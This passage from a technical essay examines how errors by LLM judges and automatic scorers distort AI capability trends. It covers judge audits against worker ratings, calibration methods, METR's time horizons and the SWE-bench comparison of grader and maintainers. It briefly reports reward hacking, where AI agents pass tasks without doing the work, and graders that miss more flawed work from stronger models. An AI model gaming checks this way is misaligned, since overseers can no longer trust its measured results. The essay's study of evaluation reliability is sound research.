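| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Workers | – | 0 | 61.1% |

Opus and the fine-tuned Qwen that saw one response at a time ranked responses equally well, but one accepted 3% of them and the other 90%. The median configuration accepted 43.9%. Of the 33 judges, 29 were too strict, giving lower scores on average than the workers did.

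GPT-OSS-120B's mean score is close to the workers', but its acceptance rate is 17.3 percentage points too high. Its scores are bunched more tightly than the workers', and many lie just above the cut-off. The workers' mean is 6.97, so a small change in scores near 7 moves a large share of responses across the cut-off.

### Why correct ordering does not fix the level

Lyu and Thompson give a general reason why a judge can order responses perfectly and still accept too few, as in the paralegal example. Multiplying all the scores for a task by a positive number and adding a constant keeps their order, but the right constant can produce any average. Each task can have its own constant, so even a perfect ordering within every task gives no information about the average across tasks or the share above a threshold.

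The nine-point scale limits how far scores can move, but it doesn't remove the problem. In one pair of real tasks, from civil engineering and psychology teaching, a judge ranked all the responses in the same order as the workers did, but scored the first task's responses lower than the workers did and the second task's higher. It also reversed the majority verdict on one of them. The audit found over 7,000 pairs of tasks in which a judge got the order right while the two averages moved in opposite directions.

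A judge can get better at ordering responses while its task averages match workers' averages less closely. When Lyu and Thompson switched the fine-tuned Qwen judge from single responses to groups with examples, its pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658. But the correlation between its task averages and the workers' fell from 0.215 to 0.096, and the correlation for occupations fell from 0.254 to 0.087. Both declines recurred on a separate validation set, for which they had fixed the thresholds for success in advance. Other judges that made a similar switch did not show a clear decline, so the result may be particular to this fine-tuned model.

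When this judge scored responses in groups, its scores were close to ranks. A response's rank within its group explained 90% of the variation in scores within groups, and only 18% of all the variation was between groups. A judge that scored purely by rank would give five responses from 2023 models the same average as five from 2026 models, because both groups would have the same set of ranks. It would show progress only if old and new models appeared in the same group, and the size of the gain would then depend on which models were in that group.

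Evaluators who choose a judge by how well it ranks therefore risk getting the acceptance share wrong. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split the test tasks in half, picked a judge configuration on one half and measured its acceptance share on the other. When they picked by pair accuracy, the acceptance share was off by 10.5 points on average. Picking by the accuracy of the acceptance share reduced this error to 5.8 points and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. When they picked by mean score, they selected GPT-OSS every time, with an error of 17.3 points.

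These figures may be optimistic for a new benchmark, because all the candidates had already been run on these tasks. Also, a judge that works well on one data set may work poorly on another. Yang and colleagues found a different best judge on each of three sets of human preferences.

### Calibrating to the quantity reported

An evaluator who has worker ratings can use them to correct the judge. The audit tried several corrections, fitting each on some tasks and testing it on others. The table gives the error in the share of acceptable responses, in percentage points, over the 32 configurations that graded nearly every response.

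| Method | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, cut at 7 | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Add a constant so that the mean is right, then cut at 7 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Calibrate to the mean rating, then cut at 7 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Calibrate to the probability of acceptance | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Ignore the judge and use the workers' average share | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Calibrating to the mean rating almost eliminated the error in the mean but left a median error of 10.7 points in the acceptance share. Suppose ten responses receive the same judge score, and workers rate six of them 8 and four of them 5. The calibrated score for all ten is the mean of those ratings, 6.8. All ten therefore fall below the acceptance cutoff of 7, although the workers accepted six.

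Calibrating acceptance directly gives each of the ten a probability of 0.6, which add up to the right total. The calibration target must be the quantity the evaluation will report, so Lyu and Thompson advise naming that quantity before selecting a judge.

The constant method, in the last row of the table, assigns the same value to every response in the test data. That value is the share of responses that workers accepted in the fitting data, about 61%. The method does as well as the calibrated judges without using the content of any response, so a pooled error of zero is not evidence that the judge contributes anything.

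The constant would be useless for measuring a trend, since it gives every AI model a score of 61% and so shows no progress. A judge with a weak signal has some of the same problem after calibration, because its probabilities stay close to the overall average. The signal was weak in this audit, where calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Much of the remaining variation may be disagreement among workers, which no judge could predict.

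Lyu and Thompson also tried prediction-powered inference. They labelled between 5% and 50% of the tasks and simulated each setting 500 times. The nominal 95% intervals had 92–98% coverage, but at every labelling budget they were 2–12% wider than intervals from the human ratings alone.

That version recalibrated the judge on the same scarce labels, and part of the extra width accounted for the uncertainty this added. Using the raw scores with a tuned weight avoided the recalibration, and the standard deviation of the estimates was then between 4% smaller and 2% larger than with human ratings alone. A predictor that explains 8.5% of the variance can reduce the standard deviation by at most 1 − √(1 − 0.085), or 4.3%, so an evaluator who already had the human ratings would have gained almost nothing from the judge.

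### Judge errors in years of progress

The human-rated trend rises by 7.9 to 10 points a year, so each error in the audit corresponds to some amount of apparent progress.

| Source of error | Points | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest judge, raw scores | 58.1 | 5.8 to 7.4 years |
| Median judge, raw scores | 24.0 | 2.4 to 3.0 years |
| Median judge, calibrated to the mean rating | 10.7 | 1.1 to 1.4 years |
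| Judge chosen for its acceptance share, raw scores | 5.8 | 7 to 9 months |

These errors would badly distort any statement about the level, such as the date at which AI can do 80% of the tasks. They distort the slope less if the judge's error rates stay constant, because the measured yearly gain then only shrinks by the factor J.

Judge drift is more harmful, and it doesn't need to be large. Suppose a judge matches the workers' ratings for the models of early 2024, but by the third quarter of 2025 its acceptance rate is five percentage points too high. On 1.5-hour tasks, the measured success rate then rises from 60% to 76%, when the true rate has only reached 71%. The measured gain is 13 points a year instead of 9. Extending the measured trend linearly in log-odds gives a success rate of 98% at the start of 2030.

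If the judge instead becomes five points too strict, the yearly gain is 5 points and the forecast for 2030 is 84%. Both forecasts fall outside the 93% to 95% band computed from the release-date coefficient. A five-point drift is small compared with the 95-point spread between judges in the audit.

Calibrating to the probability of acceptance on all the models together would bring the average error to zero but would not remove such a drift. The older models' scores would still be too low and the newer models' scores too high.

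Changing judges partway through a trend would have a much larger effect. On the same test responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts about 44% and Claude Opus 4.7 accepts 3%. An evaluator who switched from Haiku to Opus, perhaps because Opus is more capable, would record a fall of about 41 percentage points even though the responses had not changed.

### What the audit leaves untested

Each response in the audit has only one human rating, so when a judge and a worker disagree, there is no way to tell which is wrong or whether a second worker would have agreed with the judge. Random noise in the ratings would not shift their mean, so it can't explain why Opus scores three points lower. But noise can shift the share of ratings above a cut-off, so the 61.1% partly depends on how noisy single ratings are.

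The ratings are too sparse to estimate trends for single occupations. Lyu and Thompson split the raters in each occupation in half and compared the two groups' average ratings. The estimated reliability was 0.093, where 1 would mean that another set of raters and tasks would give the same occupation averages. For the 21 broad job families with enough data, it was 0.73. A chart of AI progress in one occupation would therefore show mostly noise, whoever did the grading, while a chart for a job family might be usable.

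The 33 configurations are also variations on a few models and prompts, so the spread of their results doesn't estimate how a randomly chosen judge would perform. All the responses are English text for US jobs.

The audit's most important limitation for estimating a trend is that it doesn't break down its results by the graded model's release date. It measures the difference between each judge and the workers across all the models together, but a trend estimate depends on whether that difference changes with release date. The acceptance shares don't show whether Opus is equally harsh on a 2023 model and a 2025 one.

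Some of the audit's other results suggest that it may not be. Which AI model wrote a response accounts for 5.8% of the variation in workers' scores. For the fine-tuned Qwen judge, the figure is 13.2% when it scores responses one at a time and 34.6% when it scores them together. The judge's scores therefore depend more than the workers' scores on which model wrote the response, though not necessarily in a way that favours newer models.

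Response length may be one reason. Among responses with the same worker rating, the judge that saw responses together gave longer ones higher scores, by about half a point for each standard deviation of log length. If newer models write longer answers, part of the measured progress would come from length. The survey's 700-word limit restricts that effect here, but many benchmarks have no such limit.

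More direct evidence comes from programming, where judges' verdicts can be checked against test results. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that fixed judges accepted more failed work from more capable coding agents, and that reusing an older version's calibration raised the error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

An analyst could use the workplace data to answer the question for at least two judges. Lyu and Thompson ran GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 45,796 rated responses, and the data include the name of the model that wrote each one. The analyst could split the responses into halves from older and newer models and compare the gap between the judge's and the workers' ratings in each. With roughly 23,000 responses per half, the change in that gap would have a standard error of about one point, small enough to detect the five-point drift in the example above.

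## What published trend analyses include in their error bars

Every published capability trend needs a scorer, which is a program, person or language model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Most do not use an LLM judge, but a scorer's mistakes affect a trend in the same way as a judge's. METR's time horizons rely on automatic scoring functions, and three outside reanalyses use the same scores: the paper by Nguyen and Fithian, the robustness check by ErnestScribbler, and a Bayesian analysis by Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Separately, METR (2026) compared results from the automatic grader of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, with the judgments of people who maintain the software. The workplace survey by Mertens and colleagues relied on workers' ratings.

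None of these analyses carries scorer error through to the interval around its trend.

| Analysis | What scores success | Check on the scorer | What the interval covers | Scorer error included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* | Automatic scoring functions | People review flagged runs; error rates not stated | Task families, tasks and attempts | No |
| Nguyen and Fithian | METR's scores | None | Task families, for comparisons between statistical models | No |
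| Moss | METR's scores | None | AI abilities, task difficulties and the trend | No |
| ErnestScribbler | METR's scores | None | Adds the human completion times | No |
| METR on SWE-bench | Project tests, and maintainers | Maintainers also review 47 human-written changes | Code changes | No, the human baseline counts as exact |
| Mertens and colleagues | Workers | Attention checks | Participants | No |

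### What METR's bootstrap picks up

METR's suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail. The bootstrap resamples families, tasks and attempts but keeps the recorded scores, so the confidence interval reflects scoring errors only indirectly. Suppose faulty scoring functions pass bad work on 10 of 100 tasks. One resample may contain 5 of the faulty tasks and another 15, which widens the interval. But the resamples contain 10 on average, so the interval stays centred on a score that is too high.

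METR has found faults of this kind. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. It usually did so because the description was confusing, the scoring function had an error, or an AI could easily pass without doing the work ("reward hacking"). METR also added 73 tasks, so the fall in the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days doesn't show how much the scoring errors had affected the estimate.

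The 95% interval for the new doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. The old interval ran from 129 to 211 days, so the new estimate falls just inside it. This is only weakly reassuring because, as METR points out, the intervals describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap substantially.

A test of new software for running the tasks shows the same problem more clearly. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, which is still well inside the original interval of 4.2 to 18.1. But when METR compared the results task by task, GPT-4o scored significantly higher with the old software. When an interval is wide enough to allow for a different set of tasks, a change in how the same tasks are run or scored can easily shift the estimate without moving it outside the interval.

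METR also checks completed runs for reward hacks, but any hack that reviewers miss still counts as a success, and the bootstrap does not account for the share they miss.

### Errors METR measured outside its intervals

In a March 2026 note, METR estimates how much several other choices and errors affect its horizons. The next table gives the effects on the 50% horizons of recent models. For comparison, the last row gives the effect of using the LLM judge from the earlier worked example, with a false-positive rate of 0.20, a sensitivity of 0.90 and β = 0.6. METR does not use such a judge.

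| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out public tasks | Opus 4.6 40% lower; most models within 5–10% |
| Correcting for noise in human task times | About 30% lower, with 0–60% possible |
| Fixing a mistake in the curve fitting | Up to 20% lower |
| Correcting for the example judge | 28% lower |

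METR's interval includes only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Error from the example judge would matter about as much as noise in the human times or the choice of curve, and less than the choice of tasks.

METR's curve-fitting mistake is a useful precedent because its effect depended on the model's ability. A penalty in the software made every success curve slightly too shallow. This tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. More attempts or more models would not have revealed the error, which METR corrected on 3 March 2026.

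Failures on easy tasks also have a surprisingly large effect. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after counting every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This could only raise the model's success rate, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell because the failures on short tasks had been flattening the curve. If an LLM judge had produced those failures by wrongly rejecting good work, its errors would have added three hours to the 50% horizon.

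The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve, so it isn't an independent check. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) explains that better performance on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon. False acceptances on long tasks would have the same effect.

### Correcting for noise by adding more

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between one-third and three times the task's "true" time. For tasks without a usable human time, a researcher guesses the length, and about 80% of these guesses are within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

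Some of the longest tasks probably top the list partly because someone overestimated them. This makes the best models look too capable. To estimate by how much, METR used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Estimate how much noise the task times already contain.
2. Add more noise of the same kind, refit the horizons, and repeat for 200 simulated data sets at each noise level.
3. Fit a curve that relates the horizon to the amount of added noise.
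4. Extend the curve backwards to the point where the original noise would be gone.

The correction lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With a common slope for all AI models, the correction is only 6%, but the uncorrected horizon is also lower, so the result is similar, at 7 hours 51 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from no change to a 150% increase.

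The same method could correct for an LLM judge's errors. The example judge accepts 60% of a model's outputs when 57.1% are correct. An analyst can add a second round of judge error by turning 10% of the acceptances into rejections and 20% of the rejections into acceptances. The accepted share rises to 62%, and another round raises it to 63.4%. These increases are 2 points and 1.4 points, so each is 0.7 times the one before. The original judging must then have added 2/0.7, or 2.9 points, and subtracting that from 60% gives 57.1%.

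For a percentage, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the corrected value directly. SIMEX is more useful for a time horizon, because the analyst can refit the success curve after each round of added error. SIMEX still requires the judge's error rates, which the analyst should redraw from the calibration sample, as in the previous section's simulation.

### Three reanalyses of the same scores

ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human completion times widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

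That matches the previous section's formulas for a constant judge error, which shifts all horizons together. ErnestScribbler also names an exception that the public data can't test. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the error in the human times would depend on task length, which could change the doubling time. A judge that misses more mistakes in long work could change it for the same reason.

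Nguyen and Fithian kept the human times and changed the success curve. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve for how difficulty rises with human time, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. This improved predictions for held-out tasks. The largest changes were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

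A reasonable change in one assumption therefore moved the estimate outside its error bar. The trend was more robust. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Neither of them disputes the exponential growth.

The fuller model gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarity between repeated attempts by the same AI. If a scoring function always rejects a valid solution, the model will overestimate the task's difficulty. If the function makes errors only on one AI's style of solution, the model will attribute the repeated errors to how that particular AI performs on that task. Both adjustments help describe scattered scoring errors, but neither can distinguish a faulty scoring function from a difficult task.

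Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, and warns that the interval is too narrow because the analysis treats human times as known. If the true doubling time were 4.3 months and the scorer's false-positive rate had risen from 0.10 to 0.20 over two years, as in an earlier example, the estimate would be about 4.0 months, which is inside Moss's interval. For a steady exponential trend, a scorer error of that size would be hard to notice and would not matter much.

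The shape of the trend is much less certain. Moss tried four kinds of growth, and all of them fit the existing data about equally well. The table gives the average forecast dates for two of them.

| Forecast for the 50% horizon | Exponential growth | Accelerating growth (quadratic) |
|---|---|---|
| One month of human work | September 2028 | November 2027 |
| 125 years of human work | July 2032 | December 2029 |

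If these curves fit the scores about equally well even when the analyst treats the scores as correct, a modest scoring error at one end of the data could change which curve fits best.

Horizons at 80% success depend even more on the analysis. In the discussion below Moss's post, a METR researcher compared three estimates for one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, all based on METR's scores. METR's estimate was 42 minutes. Moss's were about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length. The highest estimate is about 22 times the lowest, while using the example judge would lower an 80% horizon by only a little over a third.

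### The automatic grader and the maintainers

The SWE-bench study measured scorer error directly. The benchmark's grader runs a project's tests on AI-written code. Maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, also care whether the code follows the project's standards and whether it breaks something else. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 code changes by five AI models released between June 2024 and September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

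Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their past decisions. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68, so that 100% means "as acceptable as the human changes". On this scale, the automatic grader's scores were 24.2 points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

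The adjustment is itself a small calibration, and METR says that its intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on 47 changes and has a standard error of 6.8 points, a tenth of its value. Including this uncertainty would raise the standard error of the average gap from 2.7 to about 4.2 points, which would still leave the gap far from zero. The standard error of the yearly change in the gap would rise less, from 5.5 to about 5.8, because the same baseline adjusts every model's score.

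On whether the gap grew over time, METR is cautious.

| Models and projects compared | Yearly change in the gap, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | +9.6 | 5.5 |
| State-of-the-art models only | +4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx only | +21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |

METR calls this weak evidence that maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the grader's. That is a fair reading of the gap, but a steady gap would not mean steady error rates for the grader. METR assumes that maintainers would reject any change that fails the tests, and a check of 27 programming issues found only one exception. Under that assumption, the grader errs only by accepting changes that maintainers would reject. As models improve, they produce fewer unacceptable changes, so the gap should shrink if the grader's false-positive rate stays constant.

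The published counts allow a rough estimate of the grader's false-positive rate. The five models passed the tests on 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, and their pass rates rose by about 28 points a year. Subtracting the average gap of 24.2 points gives a maintainers' adjusted score of about 32%. The other 68% of attempts were unacceptable, and the grader passed about 35% of them (24.2/68). If that rate had stayed constant, the gap would have shrunk by about 15 points a year, but it grew by 9.6 points a year.

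Those two figures are 25 points apart, more than four times METR's standard error. The fitted lines imply a false-positive rate of about 20% for the oldest model and 48% for the newest. This calculation treats the average rate as exact. The evidence is also much weaker without GPT-5, because a constant rate would then predict a fall of 13 points a year, within one and a half standard errors of the result. In scikit-learn, the gap moved in the direction that a constant rate predicts. Still, across all five models, the error rates seem to have changed, and in the same direction as Li found for LLM judges of coding agents.

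The maintainers' reasons suggest why. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but many attempts moved from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. The newer model's unacceptable work had improved enough that the tests caught less of it.

A merge decision is also a stricter standard than the one the benchmark is meant to apply. The AI models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't regard the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do. The comparison shows how much a trend can change when the reference label changes from "passes the tests" to "a maintainer would accept it".

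### Tasks without an automatic scorer

METR's November 2026 update extends the trend to harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. The earlier suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The update also includes work that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. This is some evidence of the models' current level, but it can't be used to estimate a trend, since every model scored zero by this standard. A finer scale might show progress, but graders would also have to agree on what counts as a partly useful evaluation.

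In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. This is direct evidence that models are still imperfect judges of at least one kind of open-ended work, so basing a trend for such work on their uncorrected scores would be risky.

METR's guide to its time horizons reports that agents perform substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Comparing a software benchmark with office work therefore mixes differences in the tasks with differences in scoring.

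In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those derived from OpenAI's internal research tasks and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which is plausible, but 80% horizons are also very sensitive to scoring errors. With β = 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.90 shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.6, and one with a sensitivity of 0.82 shortens it by a factor of 10. Without the error rates of both scorers, it is hard to say how much of the 33-fold gap comes from the messiness of the work.

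### When growth outweighs scorer error

The main argument for leaving scorer error out of a long trend is that capabilities have grown by much more than the error. METR's 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of about 200, or 7.7 doublings in 35 months. The example judge would lengthen each horizon by about half a doubling. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, correcting them would delay a forecast by only about 14 months (3.3 doublings at METR's rate of one every 131 days).

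Errors that affect only the newest models also have a limited effect on the estimated trend over such a period. METR's noise correction mattered little for models before Opus 4.5. If it lowered the Opus 4.6 time horizon by 30% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between those two models would rise from 4.6 to 4.9 months.

The argument is convincing as long as the false-positive rate stays well below the success level that defines the horizon. When the rate approaches 50%, the scorer accepts nearly half of the failures on even the longest tasks, and the measured success curve hardly falls below 50%. The SWE-bench figures come close to this. If β was 0.6 and a scorer accepted all good work, a 20% false-positive rate would make the measured 50% horizon 1.8 times too long, and a 48% rate would make it about 40 times too long. The 40-fold figure is very unstable, and METR's own tasks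 have clearer success criteria than a merge decision. But a drift in the false-positive rate from 20% to 48% would add 4.5 doublings to the measured horizon, more than half of the growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

### Short windows and claims of acceleration

The same scoring error has a larger effect on a short trend, because a short trend contains less real growth. The next table shows the effect of shortening the time between the first and last models in the earlier drift example, where the true horizon doubles every four months and the newest model's horizon is estimated at 1.39 times its true length.

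| Time between the two models | Real doublings | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 | 3.7 months |
| 12 months | 3 | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 3.0 months |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 2.4 months |

METR's data show how noise in task times can affect a short-term trend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 3.6 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months later, which implies a doubling time of 3.4 months. If the correct figure for Opus is 30% lower, the doubling time is 4.9 months. That correction hardly changes the three-year trend, but it determines whether progress over those six months was faster than average.

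Sampling error is also large over short periods, and published intervals do include it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the top of that interval is 13 months of progress ahead of the bottom. Even without scorer error, an interval that wide is reason to hesitate before inferring acceleration from this model alone. Scorer error matters more when analysts combine many results to narrow the interval, because combining results does not reduce an error they share.

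WeirdML V2 was one of the measures that showed no speed-up in Epoch AI's study of acceleration, but the study had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI notes that this leaves little statistical power to detect a break in the trend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a newer finding from METR that covers roughly one year. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability but, as Nguyen and Fithian explain, doesn't convert that ability into human time.

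Each benchmark in such an index has its own scorer. If a scorer is equally lenient towards all models, the index can mostly account for this by rating the benchmark as easier. If the scorer becomes more lenient towards newer models, the index will count the change as added ability. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether scoring drift could explain part of the estimated speed-up. The drift would have to be large to explain all of the speed-up, since the interval starts at 1.3.

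### Trends in percentage points

A constant error cancels out of a doubling time but not out of a trend in success rates. In its November 2026 report on research acceleration, for example, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The next table shows what those figures would mean if they had come from a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.90 and various false-positive rates.

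| False-positive rate | March | October | Gain in points | October divided by March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring error | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 45% | 29 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 37% | 33 | 8.7 |

In both hypothetical cases, the agents improved by more than the raw figures suggest, because constant error rates shrink the measured change. Whether success doubled or rose almost ninefold depends mainly on how many failures the scorer counted as successes in March.

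Drift can reverse that conclusion. If the false-positive rate was 0.10 in March and 0.25 in October, the corrected scores are 16% and 32%, a gain of 16 points instead of the measured 23. An interval based only on the number of tasks would not include either possibility. An evaluator would have to label a sample of work from each month to narrow the range.
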